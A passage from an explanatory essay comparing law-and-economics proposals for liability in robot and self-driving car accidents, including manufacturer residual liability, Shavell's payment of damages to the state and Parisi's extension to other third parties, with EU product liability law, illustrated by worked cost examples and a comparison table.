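A passenger in a robot taxi pays part of the usage fee through the fare, which gives them a reason to travel less. A pedestrian has no contract and pays none of the fee, so it gives them no reason to walk less. Guerra and colleagues accept this as the second-best part of their rule because, they argue, pedestrians' activity affects the number of accidents less than research and robot use do. They say the law might put the residual loss on someone else where victims' activity matters most.

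Shavell (2020) proposes that those who cause accidents pay damages to the state. His model concerns collisions between two fully self-driving cars in which each side loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. If each manufacturer compensates the people in the other car, it charges its customer a fee based on $25,000. The other manufacturer covers that customer's own loss. In Shavell's example, another 1,000 miles of travel adds $750 to society's expected losses but only $375 to the traveller's fee. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, travellers bear their own losses as well as the fee, and so take account of the full $750.

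The same method would work for a robot and a pedestrian. The operator would pay for the expected harm through the fee, and the pedestrian would bear the actual harm. Both would then have the right incentive to limit their activity.

Guerra and colleagues reply that their rule compensates victims, and that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. The second point is strongest for cases like a surgical robot's mistake, which may never be discovered unless the patient complains. It is weaker for serious car crashes, which the police usually hear about anyway. Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls paying damages to the state "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He also notes that, if Shavell is right, liability systems have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

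Shavell's analysis shows a limit of the usage fee, even if no legislature adopts his proposal. Guerra and colleagues assume that the victim is never another operator, but as self-driving cars spread, more crashes will involve two of them. In those crashes, each user's fee will leave out half of the harm.

Shavell goes further and concludes that strict manufacturer liability leaves accident risks the same as they would be with no liability. But he assumes that buyers know how safe each car is and would demand some safety for their own protection. If buyers cannot judge safety, as Guerra and colleagues believe, making the manufacturer liable can still make cars safer.

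In a model by De Chiara and colleagues, a person who owns a self-driving car and pays nothing for its accidents uses it as much as possible. They propose that the manufacturer compensate the victim in full and that the car's user also pay a third party, such as the state, after each accident. The user's payment equals the harm multiplied by the share of drivers who have bought self-driving cars.

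This gives users a reason to drive less even if nobody can measure their mileage, and victims still have a reason to sue. But it doesn't limit victims' activity, and users need enough money to pay. It also works only as a substitute for the usage fee. If the operator in the worked example faced both the fee and an equal expected payment to the state, use would fall from 100 trips to about 73.

### Toll roads and swimming pools

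In *Liability or No Liability?*, Parisi (2023) extends the rule to other accidents in which a third party controls some of the risk. That party takes the manufacturer's place and pays for accidents that are nobody's fault if they result from risks it controls.

A company that runs a toll road, for example, decides how well to light and maintain the road, and it could charge drivers by the mile for the accidents it expects to pay for. If a limousine service uses the road, the fee raises its fares, so the passengers also have a reason to travel less. The company could install cameras and speed detectors to show when a driver was careless.

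Another example is a swimming pool. Existing law gives the owner a reason to repair a faulty diving board or clear a blocked exit. Under Parisi's rule, the owner would also pay when two careful swimmers collided, and so might supervise the pool more closely than the law requires. The owner could recover the cost through an entrance fee or an hourly charge. The hourly charge would do more to limit use, since a swimmer who pays only an entrance fee can stay longer at no extra cost.

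The price argument fits these cases better than it fits robots in one respect, because the injurer and the victim are often both customers. Two swimmers who collide have both paid to use the pool, while a pedestrian hit by a car has paid its manufacturer nothing. But Parisi again relies on competition to produce the right fees, and a toll road may have no close competitor on its route. Its owner could add the cost of accidents to a toll that was already too high.

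Parisi concedes that the extended rule is also second-best and that the analysis assumes the third party's safety spending matters more than how much people drive or swim. Which precaution reduces accidents most, and at what cost, is an empirical question. The answer could differ even between two pools, if one needs better supervision and the other has too many swimmers.

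## How the proposal compares with European Union law

Guerra and colleagues discuss European ideas about liability for robots, but there is no known evidence that their rule influenced EU law or that Parisi took part in an EU consultation. EU institutions have worked on the same problem since at least 2017 and have mostly chosen other solutions.

### Robots with money of their own

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood", a legal status for autonomous robots between that of a human being and a company. In one version, the law would require each robot to have registration, minimum capital and perhaps insurance, and victims would bring all their claims against the robot.

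The authors consider this idea for robots that improve themselves beyond anything their manufacturer foresaw. They think the money may be useful even without the legal status. A robot likely to harm people could post a bond, and a small share of its earnings could go into the same fund. The manufacturer or the operator might pay any claim that exceeded the fund. A more ambitious scheme would let investors own robots as they own companies. Safer robots would then earn higher profits and attract more capital, while dangerous ones would lose funding. The authors leave both schemes to future research.

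The fund deters carelessness only if the robot's owners lose the money, and they lose at most what the fund contains. If whoever chose the research spending in the worked example faced only a tenth of the expected accident losses, they would spend about 6 instead of 20, and research and accidents together would cost about 70 instead of 40. Making somebody else pay for losses beyond the fund would correct this, but lawmakers would again have to choose between the manufacturer and the operator.

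### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, the Parliament defined the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. An earlier study for the Parliament (2020) had recommended strict liability for the party best able to control and manage the risk.

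The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, took a different course in 2022, proposing a revision of the EU's product liability rules and a separate AI Liability Directive. The proposed AI directive, released on 28 September, would have kept each country's fault-based rules but made them easier for victims to use. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the damage.

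This would have done little about design limitations, because the victim could still have recovered damages only if somebody was at fault. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argued that the focus on fault was inadequate and that the risks of AI could justify strict liability across the EU.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI systems.

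Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants liability to cover testing and development as well. The revised product liability rules do not go that far, because they exempt a manufacturer that proves it did not put the product on the market or into service.

### What still counts as a defect

Those revised rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They make manufacturers strictly liable for harm to people from defective products, and "product" now includes software. Under the recitals, which explain the articles and guide courts' interpretation, software includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Courts therefore no longer have to decide whether a robot's software is a product.

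The directive covers fewer losses than the proposed rule. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If a delivery robot damages a company's van, for example, the company has no claim under the directive.

The victim must also prove that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Some design limitations would probably meet this test. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

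The slippery road example is a harder case because the car lacks information about that stretch of road but has not learned anything wrong. A court would have to decide whether the public can expect a self-driving car to cope without it. Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so a car would not be defective merely because a competitor's car could learn where such places are.

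Even if the victim proves a defect, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. But the defence can succeed when only research that nobody had done would have revealed the danger. Under the proposed rule, the manufacturer would pay in that case.

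Member states can depart from this defence within limits. Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have chosen to keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Finland's draft law leaves it out, which would bring Finland closer to the proposed rule, though victims there would still have to prove a defect.

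The effect of the defect requirement depends on how often courts find a defect. Suppose that in the worked example they found one in a quarter of the accidents that were nobody's fault, regardless of how much the manufacturer spent on research. The manufacturer would then spend 10 on research, and the total cost of research and accidents would be 50, compared with 40 under the proposed rule and 85 if the manufacturer never pays. The directive would therefore achieve most of the possible saving, but victims would bear 30 of the 40 in expected accident losses.

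### Updates and evidence

Under European Union law, a manufacturer that can still update a product's software after the sale is liable for defects caused by its updates, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. It is not liable for defects caused by the owner's failure to install an update. The proposed rule would often lead to the same result, because an operator who ignored a safety update would probably be careless.

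Unlike the proposal by Guerra and colleagues, the directive sets a time limit on claims. They generally expire ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, and ordinary updates do not restart this period. A manufacturer subject only to the directive would have little financial reason to replace a robot that had been on the market for eleven years.

The directive has rules on disclosing evidence, which the proposed rule lacks. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The recitals apply the same presumption to a product without the logging equipment that the law requires. In a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*, where a hacker found crash data that the manufacturer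 had not handed over, these rules would give the manufacturer a strong reason to disclose the data itself.

Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it, for instance because the technology is complex. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut, help victims who cannot prove that a robot was defective, but not victims of a robot that was as safe as the public could expect.

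Lawmakers would need to extend the right to evidence if they combined it with the proposed rule. The directive gives this right to the injured person and to the company that person sues. An operator whom the manufacturer blames for an accident may be neither, but would need the robot's records to show that the operator had been careful.

### One accident under both rules

The earlier example of a delivery robot that knocks over a cyclist can be moved to an EU country. The path is unusually slippery, the cyclist was careful, and the accident causes €10,000 of harm.

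| | Under the directive | Under manufacturer residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| No defect, operator careful | Cyclist bears the loss | Manufacturer pays |
| No defect, operator careless | Manufacturer owes nothing; operator pays under national negligence law | Operator pays |
| Defect, operator careful | Manufacturer pays | Manufacturer pays |
| Defect, operator careless | Manufacturer owes the full €10,000, but may recover some of it from the operator | Operator pays |

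The directive leaves other national rules in place, so in the first case a country could still give the cyclist a claim against the operator. The last case assumes that the cyclist could not bring an ordinary defect claim alongside the proposed rule.

In that last case, Article 13 of the European Union directive bars the manufacturer from reducing its liability to the cyclist on the ground that a third party also contributed to the accident. National law determines how much the manufacturer can recover from the operator. If a court divided the loss equally, each would end up bearing €5,000. If the operator were bankrupt, the manufacturer would bear the whole loss, much as under the rule that Hay and Spier described in 2005.

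Unlike the proposed rule, this gives the manufacturer a reason to make robots safer when operators are careless. Under the recitals, a manufacturer may have to foresee a lapse of concentration, so a robot that becomes dangerous whenever its operator looks away could be defective.

The disadvantage is that a careless operator pays less and so has less reason to be careful. In the worked example, the operator would still take due care if carelessness made them liable for only half of the expected loss, because the cheapest careless choice would cost about 36, compared with 30 for due care. An operator facing a much smaller share, or one with no money, might choose differently.

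The rules also differ when only the cyclist was careless. The cyclist then gets nothing under the proposed rule, but can still recover part of the loss under the directive if the robot was defective and the court reduces the compensation instead of refusing it.

### How far the member states have got

The new directive applies to products released after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Most robots already in use will therefore remain under the old law.

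Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden will probably be late, because its bill, which parliament was due to vote on in November, would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

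National laws may also differ once they are in force. Finland and Sweden, for example, have drafted a lower threshold for presuming a defect when proof is difficult. Reed Smith doubts that this is clearly allowed, because the directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### An operator or the manufacturer?

Bertolini thinks the revised directive does not go far enough for AI, because victims still have to show a lack of safety and manufacturers keep the state-of-knowledge defence. He ranks keeping the AI Liability Directive as it stood below withdrawing it. He recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.

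The main reason for making a single operator liable is that several companies may have contributed to an accident, and finding out which one caused it is slow and expensive. The victim then knows whom to sue and doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. The operator can insure against the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from other companies in the supply chain. A common EU rule would also spare businesses from complying with different national ones.

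Guerra and colleagues choose the manufacturer instead, because it decides how much to spend on safety research. The two proposals lead to much the same result for a taxi company that builds its own driverless cars, but they differ when one company builds the robot and another uses it.

Suppose the operator in the worked example is strictly liable and cannot recover anything from the manufacturer, which spends only 5 on research. The operator compensates by taking much more care. At 100 trips, care, research and accidents together cost about 83, compared with 70 under manufacturer residual liability. Letting the operator recover money from the manufacturer could restore the manufacturer's incentive to do research. But if the operator had to prove the robot was defective, the two companies would have the same argument over design limitations that victims have now.

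Bertolini relies less on liability to make products safe. The study finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and gives more credit to safety legislation and companies' concern for their reputation. This challenges the authors' case for holding the manufacturer liable, although Bertolini does not direct it at their rule. But the study also finds that victims brought few cases under the 1985 directive and won even fewer. Manufacturers who rarely had to pay had little reason to respond, so their behavior under the directive is weak evidence of how they would act if they had to pay for every accident that was nobody's fault.
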